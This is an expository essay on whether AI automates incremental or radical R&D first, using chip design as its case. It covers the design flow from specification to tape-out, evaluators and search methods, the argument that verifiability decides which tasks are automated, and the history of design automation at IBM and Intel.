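# Which research and development tasks are automated first: incremental design improvement or radical innovation?

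## What counts as incremental or radical, and how is a chip designed?

Companies, universities and governments do research and development (R&D) to produce new knowledge and turn it into products and processes. Most R&D makes existing things somewhat better, such as a quieter motor, a cheaper battery or a slightly faster processor. A small part uses a principle that nobody had used for that purpose before, as when the transistor replaced the vacuum tube. Scholars of innovation call the two ends of this range incremental and radical. Software has automated parts of engineering work since the 1950s, and people are now trying to automate much larger parts with artificial intelligence (AI). This raises the question of where along the range AI will automate R&D first.

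The usual answer is that computers will take over incremental work, where the methods are familiar and everyone agrees on what counts as better, well before work that needs a new method. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a similar claim in its review of the economics. In Joshua Gans's models, AI of limited power makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists shift toward incremental research, and only much more capable AI leads them to novel questions. Those models concern what people choose to work on, which is not quite the same as what machines can do. Routine engineering also tends to be both familiar and easy to score, so either property could explain its early automation. Chip design is a good place to separate these explanations because its tasks range from routine to very inventive, and engineers have written programs that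 score many but not all of them.

### Incremental and radical innovation

The standard definitions come from management research of around 1990. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) divides an organisation's effort into exploitation, which means refining and carrying out what it already knows how to do, and exploration, which means search, experimentation, risk taking and discovery. The two compete for the same money and people. The returns from exploration are less certain and arrive later, while feedback on exploitation is quick and clear. March worried that organisations which learn from feedback therefore improve faster at exploitation than at exploration, and can end up highly competent at an inferior activity.

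March's distinction concerns effort, while *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) classifies innovations by what changes in the product. A product has components, each of which embodies a basic design concept (an electric motor is one way to turn a fan), and an architecture, which is how the components link together. An innovation can change the concepts, the links, both or neither, which gives four types. In the paper's example of a company that makes large ceiling fans, a better blade or a stronger motor is an incremental innovation because the concepts and links stay the same. Central air conditioning is radical because it introduces compressors and refrigerants, and new relations among all the parts. A small portable fan is architectural because it has much the same blade, motor and controls, but the parts affect one another in new ways. Modular innovation changes a concept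 but leaves the links alone, as when digital dialling replaced analog dialling in telephones. In the paper, the differences between these types are matters of degree.

Their main case comes from chipmaking. An aligner prints a circuit pattern by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The first commercial aligners pressed the mask against the wafer. Between 1968 and 1973, engineers at Kasper Instruments improved these contact aligners until the smallest feature they could print shrank from fifteen microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to five. This was skilled, incremental work. The proximity aligner, which came next, holds the mask a small distance above the wafer so that neither damages the other. Its parts were nearly the same, but the machine now depended on holding that gap exactly. Kasper treated it as a routine extension of the product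 line, and its version worked badly. When Canon brought out a good one, a team at Kasper judged it by the criteria they used for contact aligners and concluded that it was a copy of their own machine. They had not looked at the redesigned gap mechanism, because on a contact aligner it hardly mattered.

In engineering, an incremental improvement is a better version of an existing design, reached with known methods and judged by a known measure. A radical innovation is a design or process that needs a new method or principle, and often a new way of judging success. Economists tend to express this difference as a distance. Bazzichi and colleagues represent ideas as points in a network, with dissimilar ideas far apart. Combining neighbouring ideas gives incremental advances, while combining distant ones fails more often but gives radical advances when it succeeds. In models of this kind, "distance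 from existing knowledge" is how far a research question lies from questions already answered.

### Three properties inside one word

Writers on innovation do not agree on what "radical" means. Verhoeven, Kovacs and colleagues (2025), in *More or the same?*, read 60 highly cited papers on exceptional innovation, 15 of which used the label "radical". Seven of those 15 defined the word by novelty, two by impact and four by both. The other two did not define it.

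A design's method can be novel without its gain being large, and vice versa. Observers can judge novelty when a design appears, by comparing it with earlier practice, but they can judge impact only in hindsight. Optical lithography improved from features of fifteen or twenty microns to less than half a micron, a gain of thirtyfold or more, while its basic concepts (visible light, a mask, a mechanical stage) stayed the same. Writing patterns directly with a beam of electrons was radical in method, but it had still not reached wide use in full-scale production when Henderson and Clark wrote. Some definitions require both novelty and impact. Dahlin and Behrens (2005), in *When is an invention really radical?*, required an invention to be novel, unique and influential on later technology, and found that 6 of 581 tennis-racket patents qualified. Industry experts regarded two of the six, the oversized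 and the wide-body racket, as radical.

Tasks also differ in whether someone fixed the goal, and a way to measure it, before the work began. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists the marks of a well-structured problem, the first of which is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical procedure for applying it. An architect designing an original house has no such test at the start, while one using a standard plan more or less does. Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and added that most problems become well structured only after someone has prepared them.

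A fixed test does not make a problem routine, however. In Simon's own example, proving a theorem in formal logic, a program can check a finished proof, but finding a hard one may take an idea from outside the terms in which the problem was posed. So a task can need a very new method and still have a settled measure. A task can also be familiar but lack a settled measure, as when a company plans the next model of an existing product and argues for months about what its customers want. Simon's list also requires that applying the test take only a practicable amount of computation, but a measure that everyone accepts may still require months of work in a factory.

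### From specification to tape-out

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a technical report from the company Verkor, puts the cost of bringing a new leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million. The process takes 18 to 36 months, even with a team of hundreds. Most of that effort goes into a sequence of steps that has become fairly standard for digital chips.

The project starts with a specification, which states what the chip must do and within what limits. Krishna and colleagues' specification for a small processor is only 219 words long, far shorter than a commercial one. It lists the instructions the processor must handle, requires a design that works through each instruction in five stages, and sets a target of 1.6 billion clock cycles per second (1.6 GHz). It also names the benchmark program on which the processor should score as high as possible.

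Engineers derive the chip's architecture from the specification, deciding what the main blocks are, what each one does and how they connect. According to Weng Fook Lee's textbook *Verilog Coding for Logic Synthesis*, the architecture strongly affects how fast the chip can run and how much silicon it uses.

Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. A register stores a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and RTL code states how each register's next value follows from the current ones. It does not specify which physical gates will do the computing.

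Verification checks that the RTL does what the specification requires. The usual tool is a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated copy of the design and compares the results with a trusted reference. For a processor, the reference can be an existing simulator of the same instruction set. In the Verkor project, such a comparison showed the processor writing a value to register 5 where the reference wrote one to register 2. The processor had jumped to a new place in the program without discarding the instructions it had already fetched from the old place. Design teams spend heavily on verification to catch bugs like this before manufacturing, because a single manufacturing run can cost tens of millions of dollars. Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that verification accounts for more than half of total spending, and Zang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Dawn of Agentic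 EDA*, put it at more than 60% of the design cycle.

In the next step, logic synthesis, a program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic cells and the connections between them. The remaining steps give the design a physical layout. Engineers first arrange the large blocks, such as memories, on the surface of the chip. This is called macro placement and is part of floorplanning. Placement software then finds positions for the small cells, of which a big chip has many millions, and routing software draws the wires that connect them through several layers of metal.

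Once the layout is done, engineers check the timing again, because the wires' resistance and capacitance slow signals down. A program extracts these quantities from the layout. Other programs check that the shapes obey the factory's rules on spacing and width, and that the layout still matches the netlist. The team then sends the finished layout file to be manufactured, a step called tape-out.

Real projects often return to earlier steps. If a signal turns out too slow after routing, someone may have to change the RTL and repeat every later step. Krishna and colleagues call such late changes the most expensive and painful part of the process. Transfers between steps also cause problems. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, point out that placement and routing need timing targets and cell data as well as the netlist, and that one out-of-date file among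 these can spoil the result even when the netlist is fine. Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that carries out or checks all these steps.

Digital designers rely on several layers that they don't design themselves. Synthesis picks cells from a library, in which each cell is a ready-made group of transistors that performs one logical function, such as AND. The cells depend on the transistor, whose shape and materials determine how fast it switches and how much current leaks through when it is off. The transistor depends on the manufacturing process, the series of printing, etching and deposition steps that builds it on the wafer. Other engineers work on these layers, on slower schedules, and their advances change what every designer who builds on them can achieve. Designers of analog circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio waves, instead choose an arrangement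 of individual transistors, called a topology, and then set the size of each one.

### How a program scores a design

Engineers usually judge a layout by power, performance and area (PPA). Power is the electricity the chip draws, performance is mostly how fast its clock can run, and area is the silicon it covers, which affects the cost of each chip. Improving one tends to worsen another. For example, larger cells often make a slow path faster, but they take up more area and draw more power, so a team has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

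An evaluator is a program that scores a candidate design without a person and without anyone building it. Timing analysis is a good example. A signal must travel from one register to the next within one clock cycle, and at 1.6 GHz a cycle lasts 0.625 nanoseconds. Leaving small safety margins aside, the program adds up the delays of the gates and wires along each path and computes

slack = clock period − path delay.

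A path that takes 0.70 nanoseconds has a slack of −0.075 nanoseconds, and the chip cannot run at that speed until someone shortens the path. Other evaluators give only a pass or a fail. For example, after software rearranges a netlist to make it smaller, an equivalence check determines whether the new version still computes the same thing. If it does not, the new version cannot be used, however much area it saves.

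Computing PPA properly requires running placement, routing and timing analysis on the whole design, which is slow for a large chip. Engineers therefore use proxy objectives, which are approximate scores that stand in for final quality. Half-perimeter wirelength is a common one for placement. For every group of points that must share a wire, the program draws the smallest rectangle around them and adds its width to its height, then sums the results over all the groups. The total is quick to compute and gives a fair estimate of how much wire the chip will need, but it doesn't measure whether the wires will fit or whether the critical signals will arrive on time. Simon described the same difficulty in chess, where the move with the best approximate score may still be far from the winning move.

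Once engineers have an evaluator, they can design by search, trying many variants and keeping those that score best. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward, making it more likely to repeat the kinds of choices that led to good scores. In macro placement, each choice puts one block on the chip, and the reward depends on the finished arrangement. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate designs, alters or combines the best of them, scores the new designs and discards the worst. It doesn't require a theory of why a design is good, only a score that is practical to compute thousands of times. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text and code) that plans, runs tools and corrects its own work over many steps. In chip design, the tools are mostly the simulators, synthesis programs and layout programs that engineers already use, and the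 agent revises the design based on their output.

### Rating eleven tasks

Particular tasks can be rated on novelty, gain and whether a measure is fixed in advance, regardless of whether a person or a machine does them. "Gain" here means how much a successful attempt typically improves on the best existing design. The row on the proximity aligner follows Henderson and Clark. The other rows are judgements, and a specialist might reasonably rate some of them slightly higher or lower.

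| Task | Is the method new? | Is the gain large? | Were the goal and its measure fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning tool settings for an existing design | No | Usually small | Yes: PPA |
| Macro placement | No | Small to moderate | Yes: PPA, with wirelength and congestion as proxies |
| Moving a finished design to a new manufacturing process | No | Often large, but mostly owed to the process | Yes: same function, new PPA targets |
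| A simple processor for a standard instruction set | No | Small or none | Yes: agreement with a reference simulator, then PPA |
| The specification for a product's next version | No | Usually small | No: customers, marketing and engineers must settle what counts as better |
| A cache policy (the rule for which data to keep in fast memory) | Partly: new rule, known mechanism | Small to moderate | Yes: how often programs find their data there |
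| A new analog circuit topology | Yes, in the arrangement; the parts are known | Varies widely | Mostly: amplification, noise, power and similar quantities |
| The first proximity aligner | Partly: known parts, new links | Better yield, at some cost in feature size | Partly: yield was a known measure, but the gap had hardly mattered before |
| The first systolic array (a grid of simple units that pass data to their neighbours in step with the clock) | Yes, in the arrangement | Large, for matrix arithmetic | Partly: speed was measurable, but not which calculations deserved special hardware |
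| The first commercial microprocessor | Yes, in part | Very large | No: the customer had wanted chips for a calculator |
| A new transistor type | Yes | Large if it works | Mostly: speed, leakage and yield, finally measured on test wafers |

Several of these tasks don't help to decide whether novelty or difficulty of scoring determines the order of automation. Macro placement uses known methods and has a settled measure, so it should be automated early in either case. Tasks with only one of these barriers are more informative. A new analog topology needs invention, but a simulator can score it quickly, so it should resist automation if novelty is the barrier and be automated fairly soon if scoring is. Writing the next version's specification is the opposite case, because the work is familiar but has no agreed score. A new transistor is harder to classify. Its measures are mostly settled,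 but a simulation counts as a score only to the extent that it predicts what the factory will produce.

### What "automated" can mean

People also use "automated" to mean different things. Most often they mean that software does one step. An engineer sets the constraints, a synthesis or routing program solves the problem, and the engineer looks at the result before moving to the next step.

A much stronger meaning is that software carries out a whole project. Zang and colleagues set out a scale modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. It runs from manual layout (level 0), through programs that solve separate sub-problems (level 1) and machine learning that predicts results or suggests settings (level 2), to agents that carry out tasks under human supervision (level 3). At level 4, a person states only the intent and the software does everything from the RTL to the finished layout.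 Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that stay inside one stage from agents that cross between stages. RTLFixer takes in faulty RTL and returns repaired RTL, while ChatEDA runs the tools from RTL to a layout file. The survey covers 115 systems, including one from 2023 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. These counts reflect how much researchers are trying, but are little evidence of how well the systems work.

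Automating many steps can leave a project nearly as slow as before. If verification takes half the time and every other step becomes instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast. Verification is then a bottleneck, a task that limits the project's speed however fast the other steps become.

Finally, "automated" may mean that fewer people have jobs. Automation in the other senses need not have this effect, because it removes people from particular tasks but also makes the remaining work more productive and creates new tasks. Bazzichi and colleagues, reviewing the economics of automation, note that productivity gains need not change employment in proportion. In chip design, software has taken over one step after another for decades, yet Zang and colleagues describe design teams as still growing, though far more slowly than the number of transistors on a chip. A claim about which tasks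 computers take over first therefore has to be tested on design steps and projects, since headcounts in the industry are poor evidence for or against it.

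## Why would incremental design work be automated first?

The labour economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) gave an early answer to which tasks computers take over in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Weaving patterns from punched cards, as the Jacquard loom of 1801 did, is routine by this definition, and so is keeping a company's accounts. They list forming and testing hypotheses among the nonroutine tasks, along with medical diagnosis and legal writing, and predict that computers will make the people who do these tasks more productive without replacing them.

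In the paper's model, output Q depends on routine labour L_R, nonroutine labour L_N and computer capital C:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Computers can replace routine workers, while nonroutine workers become more valuable as firms buy more computing power. When the price of computing falls, pay for routine work also falls and workers move toward nonroutine tasks. US job data fit this pattern. On a scale that sets each kind of task at 50 in 1960, the routine cognitive content of work fell to about 44 by 1998, while the nonroutine analytic content rose to about 59. These figures are averages over the whole economy, so they are weak evidence about research and development.

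If incremental design consisted of following rules, it would obviously go first. Much of it doesn't. Nobody can write rules that lead straight to a good position for every block on a chip, so engineers have software search for one with the help of an evaluator. The case for incremental work going first therefore rests on more than explicit rules. It rests on five properties that such work usually has:

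- Someone has stated the goal in advance.
- An evaluator exists, so a program can score each candidate.
- The options fit a fixed representation, such as a list of settings or a set of coordinates.
- Engineers have done similar jobs before and kept the results.
- The job will come up again, so many uses share the cost of building a tool.

Work that needs a new method often lacks several of these at once.

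### A stated goal and a fast evaluator

A program can search for the best design only if somebody has defined "best". Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, says that if engineers ask a model for the best chip for AI without a formal definition, it will produce something or anything, and they will end up playing "whack-a-mole". For the next version of an existing layout, engineers can reuse most of the last version's definition, because the chip must perform the same function with less power or a faster clock. They have little to reuse for a new kind of product. The first commercial microprocessor, for example, came from an order for calculator chips. A definition of "best" written for that order would have left out the chip's usefulness in other products, which turned out to matter most.

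Even with a clear goal, a team has to measure each candidate. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to score a chip layout. One machine can run 144 trials a day, and 1,000 machines can run 144,000. If the only trusted test is to manufacture the design and measure the silicon, and each round takes four months, the team gets three rounds a year. It can put many variants on one test wafer, but it can use the results to revise its ideas only twice that year.

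These figures are illustrative, but the size of the gap changes what sort of designer can succeed. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model the search for a working design as a series of tests, each with the same probability γ of success, so that the expected number of tests is 1/γ. If each test takes time t, and m tests run side by side, the expected wait is about

T = t / (m × γ).

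With the ten-minute evaluator and 1,000 machines, a method whose suggestions work one time in a million takes about a week to find one that works. With only three tests a year, a method must be right about one time in three to succeed in a year on average. Very poor guesses are therefore good enough when evaluation is fast, but good guesses are needed when tests are slow, and until recently only people with theories and long experience could supply them.

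The evaluator also has to be accurate. In a search that runs 144,000 trials a day, any trial could find a design that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator. This is more of a problem for new methods, because engineers calibrate their simulators against existing devices. A simulator may be accurate to within a few percent for a slightly smaller transistor of the usual kind but badly wrong for one that works on a different principle. The team then has to fabricate the transistor to test it, which limits them to a few rounds a year.

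### A fixed set of options

A search program needs a way to represent every candidate it might try. Tool settings can be represented as a list of numbers, and a macro placement as a set of positions for blocks on a chip. The representation also limits what the program can find. Software that only moves blocks around cannot produce a design that works without one of them.

Agrawal and colleagues build this limit into their account of research, which they divide into four stages: generating a question, generating an idea, generating specific designs, and testing them. Research productivity in their model is the product of the productivities of the four stages,

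ω = α × β × γ × δ,

where γ is the same success probability as before. In their main example, a team wants a drug that binds to a faulty protein. The idea stage identifies a family of molecules to look in and the criteria for success, and the design stage picks candidates from that family. They think AI has so far helped most with design. To explain why, they cite three conditions from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: the space of combinations is too large to search exhaustively, the objective is clear, and there are enough data, real or simulated, to train a model. The question and idea stages depend more on judgement, because somebody has to notice that a fact is surprising, or see that two ideas belong together.

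Their best example comes from chemistry. Richard Robson shared a Nobel Prize for the idea of metal-organic frameworks, crystals in which metal ions link molecules into a regular structure full of large cavities. Robson drew an analogy with diamond, where each carbon atom bonds to four others, and expected copper ions and four-armed molecules to form a similarly regular structure. Most chemists of the time would have expected a disordered tangle. Robson's work opened up an enormous set of frameworks to search, where there had been none before. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech later used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens frameworks for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Having a large set to search did not make the simulated scores reliable. Critics questioned whether the candidates the model picked could bind the gas well enough, and a member of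 the team replied that the aim had been to try out better techniques, not to identify new materials conclusively.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a similar division within the automation of AI research. Software could already search for better neural-network designs and training settings, but only within search spaces that people had defined. Drexler expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". This gives the usual order some support, but less than his term "incremental automation" might suggest. He uses it to mean that tasks are automated one after another, which could happen in any order, and he states that his model needs no assumption about the order in which particular research tasks are automated.

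Language models have loosened this constraint since then. They write code, which can express almost any digital circuit, including ones that no list of settings would contain. They can also help set up a problem. In Tom's Hardware, Markov gives the example of the metal network that carries power across a chip. Engineers sometimes describe its geometry in ordinary language, which someone then has to translate into a formal description that a tool can use. This took a couple of days by hand and now takes a couple of hours with AI, although a person still has to check the output. The gain is modest, but it speeds up the preparation that Simon thought most problems need.

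### Past examples

A company that has designed chips for twenty years has a large store of layouts, tool settings and results. A model trained on them can often guess which settings will suit the next design without running every tool. Agrawal and colleagues describe this kind of interpolation, or filling in between known cases, as the main strength of current AI. They expect much less from it in theoretical physics, where an important new idea may have no known cases near it. They cite Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41 million scientific papers, which is consistent with this view. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so these figures don't prove that AI caused either difference.

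A new method has few recorded successes, and old successes can mislead, as they misled Kasper's engineers about Canon's aligner. Borivoje Nikolić, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Tom's Hardware that people who move a circuit to a new manufacturing process tend to assume its old arrangement is still close to the best one. He thinks AI may not have that barrier. This is plausible for a program that tries arrangements in a simulator and keeps whatever scores well, but a model trained mainly on human circuits could easily reproduce the same bias.

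The lack of past examples is also less of an obstacle if a good evaluator exists, because a program can then generate its own. Hassabis's third condition allows for this, since simulated data count. A program that has scored a million random circuits can learn from all of them, even if no engineer ever drew anything similar. If the only way to test a design is to manufacture the chip, the program gets new examples only as fast as chips can be made.

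### Spreading the cost of a tool

A tool has to earn back what it cost. Suppose a company spends $5 million to build one, and each use saves $50,000 of engineers' time. The tool breaks even after

5,000,000 / 50,000 = 100 uses.

A software vendor whose customers all need to place and route their chips will pass that number quickly. A company that would use the tool only once would lose $4.95 million by building it, so it pays people to do the job, even if a program could do it. Work on a new method usually isn't repeated often enough to recover the cost of automating it. The first team to build a new kind of device has problems that nobody has had before, and by the time those problems are common, the method is no longer new.

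This argument was strong when every task needed its own software, and Drexler's 2019 report largely imagined such a world. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later critique, reads the report as broadly describing a world where developers train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. It objects that this omits foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Drexler concedes much of the point in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review of the original report. The report had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but one general technology now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Some specialisation through further training or carefully written instructions is still worthwhile, because it makes the models cheaper and more reliable.

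Cheaper adaptation makes one-off work worth trying to automate. If a team can adapt a general model to a task for $20,000, and each use still saves $50,000, the effort pays for itself the first time. Even at $200,000, it takes only four uses to break even.

The company must still pay to check the results. If the one-off task needs its own evaluator, and that evaluator costs $5 million, the company again needs 100 uses to justify the expense. A general model can help write the evaluator, but it cannot supply measurements of a device that nobody has made. The cost argument has therefore weakened mainly for novel work that existing tools can score.

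### Novelty or checkability?

Only two of the five properties have much to do with novelty. A new method has few past examples by definition, and its first use is a one-off. But simulation can make up for missing examples, and general-purpose models have made one-off attempts require little effort. The other three properties (a stated goal, an evaluator and a fixed representation) describe how someone has set up the task. A problem can have all three and still need an approach that nobody has thought of.

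This leads to a rival hypothesis that the order of automation depends on whether a computer can check a result quickly and cheaply. On this view, novel work usually comes later only because it is usually harder to check. AI could produce a radical result early if it is easy to check this way, while incremental work without such a check could stay with people for a long time.

AI researchers have proposed versions of this hypothesis that are not specific to chips. Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), calls verifiability the most predictive feature of a task because it determines how far an AI system can practise. Practice requires an environment that resets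 after each attempt, allows a great many attempts, and rewards each one automatically. A timing simulator meets all three conditions, while a chip factory meets none of them very well.

O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* also quotes Karpathy's contrast with older programs. Traditional software "easily automates what you can specify", while software that learns easily automates what you can verify. This contrast connects the rival hypothesis to the economists' account, because Autor and colleagues classed tasks by whether someone could specify the procedure, not by novelty. They counted driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as nonroutine because no programmer could write down how to do them, although most adults do both without much thought. In a footnote, they say neural networks had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Once a program can learn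 a procedure by trial, nobody has to specify it, but somebody still has to supply a way of telling good attempts from bad ones.

Agrawal and colleagues' chapter contains some evidence for the rival hypothesis, although they argue that human judgement will remain important. They note that a machine-learning research team can test new code almost immediately and run thousands of experiments a day, whereas the costly synthesis of real samples slows research in materials science.

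Agrawal and colleagues also discuss ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. They call it a "quintessential example" of abductive reasoning, or guessing an explanation that would account for the facts, which they treat as a human strength. In early 2024 leading models struggled to get more than 9% of the puzzles right, but by the end of the year the best system scored 87.5%. On a harder second version, AI scores rose from a few percent to 54% by January 2026, against 60% for individual people. Every puzzle needs a rule that the solver has not met, which ought to favour people if novelty is what stops machines. But the puzzles are tiny compared with a research project, and each has an exact answer that a program can check instantly. Agrawal and colleagues still expect human judgement to keep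 an advantage for about the next ten years, though they present this as a working assumption.

The rival hypothesis fits poorly with problems whose solutions are easy to check but nearly impossible to find. Suppose that a new method is so far from anything known that only one suggestion in a million billion would work. With the ten-minute evaluator and 1,000 machines, the expected wait is about 19 million years. A pass-or-fail test makes the search harder because it gives a near miss the same result as a wild guess, so the search can't build on near misses. Wei's prediction covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and novelty may be a large factor in whether a given system can solve a task.

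AI also learns by imitation, which needs examples but no automatic score. Language models draft letters and summaries that no program can grade reliably, because they were trained on so many. In Markov's power-network example from chip design, AI took over most of the translation into formal terms while people kept checking the output. Familiar work can therefore be automated early without an automatic check, whereas work that needs a new method offers no examples to imitate. This is probably the best argument for keeping novelty in the explanation.

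In the formula for the expected wait, the usual claim is that tasks differ mainly in γ, the chance that a suggestion works, which falls as the work gets further from what anyone has done before. The rival claim is that they differ mainly in t, the time a test takes. Better models raise γ, and they could take over even slowly tested work if their suggestions come to work more often than experts' do. But they do little to shorten t when the test happens in a factory, and slow tests also provide little feedback for improving a model's suggestions. Good tests of the two claims include open questions in mathematics, which are novel but often quick to check, and analog circuit design, where computers were slow to take over even incremental work.

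## What did design software automate before machine learning, and in what order?

By the late 1950s, developing a computer at IBM involved much work besides inventing circuits. *The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams* (Kloomok, Case and Graff, 1958) lists drafting and checking diagrams, assigning components to circuit cards and cards to panels, routing thousands of wires, and producing paperwork for the factory and repair staff, and calls this work "routine and repetitive". IBM wrote programs for its existing 704 and 705 computers to do part of this work for the new 7000 series. The Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs* credits IBM with pioneering electronic design automation in these years.

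### Drawing, checking and wiring

An engineer sketched a page of logic on a form, and clerks converted the sketch into codes for punched cards. The clerks needed about a week of training and no knowledge of circuits. One program added the page to a master tape that held the whole history of the design. Another checked the page against the engineers' rules, such as which circuits could drive which others, and a third printed a clean diagram. Checking took about 70 seconds of computer time per page, while coding and punching took two and a half to three hours of labour.

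The panel wiring program went further by making design decisions. A panel held circuit cards with 300 to 1,200 connections between them. The program first chose routes that kept the total length of wire short. It then estimated the electrical noise between wires and, where the noise exceeded a limit, rerouted a wire or switched to a twisted pair or a coaxial cable. Kloomok and colleagues write that doing this job by hand "taxes human capacity". The program took about 20 minutes for a typical panel.

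Drawing diagrams was surprisingly hard to automate. The printing program left every block where the engineer had put it and worked out only the lines between them, partly because the engineer would have had trouble following a rearranged page. Case, Correia and colleagues report in *Design Automation in IBM* that it took several more years of work before even the lines began to look as good as a draftsman's. Part of the reason is probably that nobody had a formula for what makes a diagram pleasant to read, whereas a program can add up wire lengths.

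### Simulation and routing

In the 1960s, IBM added programs that simulated a design's logic before anyone built it. Researchers at Berkeley developed SPICE, which computes the voltages in a circuit over time from a list of its components. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues recall in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* that Intel's engineers did most of their design work in the 1970s with pencil and paper, and used a version of SPICE only on circuits of up to a few hundred transistors.

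A simulator also had to suit the way engineers designed chips. In the mid-1970s Intel wrote a logic simulator called LOCIS and tried it on the 8086 processor. Its standard models of logic gates did not fit the unusual transistor arrangements that Intel's designers favoured, and the simulator produced too many irrelevant warnings about timing. For the 8087, a companion chip for arithmetic, engineers then described the chip's behaviour in an ordinary FORTRAN program instead.

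Wiring became harder in the 1960s, when IBM replaced most of the loose wires on its panels with metal tracks etched onto boards, because tracks on the same layer, unlike loose wires, cannot cross. IBM's software routed as many connections as it could with a simple procedure and used a "maze-running" method for the rest, which Edward Moore had suggested and C. Y. Lee of Bell Laboratories published in 1961.

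Lee's method divides the board into a grid of squares, some of which components or earlier wires already occupy. Jiang, in *Maze (Area) and Global Routing*, presents it as a wave that spreads from the starting point. In this small example, the program has to connect S to T around a wall:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | S | 1 | wall | 7 | T |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | wall | 6 | 7 |
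| Row 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The program writes 1 in every free square next to S, then 2 in every free, unnumbered square next to a 1, and so on until it reaches T, here at step 8. It then traces a path back from T, each time moving to a neighbouring square whose number is lower by one, until it reaches S. The squares on this path become the wire. Each square's number is the length of the shortest route to it from S, so no other path is shorter than the one the program finds. The program always finds a path if one exists. In this grid, the wall increases the distance from four steps to eight.

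That guarantee covers only one wire at a time. Each finished wire blocks later ones, so whether they all fit can depend on the routing order. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method of finding it stays practical as the number of wires grows. When some wires can't be routed, the software can remove others from the crowded areas and try again. On IBM's boards, maze-running raised the share of completed connections to 80–100%. Engineers fitted the rest by hand or attached loose yellow wires to the surface. They could not add loose wires to a chip, so they finished its last few connections at a terminal.

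### Placement by simulated annealing

Engineers decided themselves where to place the parts in IBM's early transistor computers, and programs began to help in the 1960s. A program can't try every arrangement, because even 98 chips on a board with 100 sites can be arranged in more than 10^157 ways.

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, borrowed a method from physics. A molten substance that cools slowly can settle into an orderly crystal with low energy, while one that cools fast freezes with many defects. They treated the score of a layout as its energy E, with lower scores being better, and proceeded as follows:

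1. Start from any arrangement and choose a high "temperature" T, which is simply a number in the same units as the score.
2. Swap the contents of two sites and compute the change in the score, ΔE.
3. If the score has not risen, keep the swap. If it has risen, keep the swap with probability e^(−ΔE/T), and otherwise undo it.
4. After many swaps, lower T a little and return to step 2. Stop when the arrangement no longer changes.

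If a swap makes the score worse by 2, the program keeps it 82% of the time at T = 10, 14% of the time at T = 1, and practically never at T = 0.1. Accepting worse swaps early on lets the search escape from mediocre arrangements that no single swap can improve. In a related test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues divided a processor of about 5,000 gates between two chips. Accepting only improvements produced chips with about 700 pins, while annealing produced chips with 353 and 321.

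Their placement test used 98 chips from IBM's 3081 computer. The program scored each layout by adding a penalty for crowding to an estimate of total wire length, the half-perimeter estimate that engineers still use. After 250,000 attempted swaps, which took 12 minutes, the layout needed about 10% less wire than the designers' own, and its peaks of crowding were about 30% lower. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the score gave no special weight to the chips with the tightest timing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues think the designers had crowded the middle of the board because those chips sat there. Decades later, machine-learning placement methods still relied on proxy objectives of this kind.

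### Logic synthesis at Intel

Intel's 4004 processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, the 286 had 134,000 in 1982, and the 486 had 1.2 million in 1989. For the 286, engineers wrote a register-transfer level (RTL) model, translated it by hand into gates and transistors, and simulated both versions to check that they matched. Intel doubted that it could afford, find, train or manage a team large enough to design the 486 this way. About 100 people eventually worked on the 486.

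The company turned to researchers at Berkeley. For the 386 (275,000 transistors, 1985), synthesis software simplified most of the control logic, the circuitry that directs the rest of the processor. An annealing program called TimberWolf then placed the cells.

For the 486, Intel built a system that turned RTL into a layout without a hand-drawn schematic. The system separated the registers from the logic between them, minimised that logic as a network of generic gates, replaced the generic gates with gates from a cell library, and passed the netlist to the placement and routing programs. For the minimisation, Intel used an experimental program that graduate students at Berkeley were still writing.

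Even then, the system handled only control logic. Engineers drew the datapath, the regular circuitry that does the arithmetic, by hand because they wanted it dense and fast. By the time of the Pentium in 1993, control logic "was no longer a problem", but drawing the datapath by hand was delaying the project.

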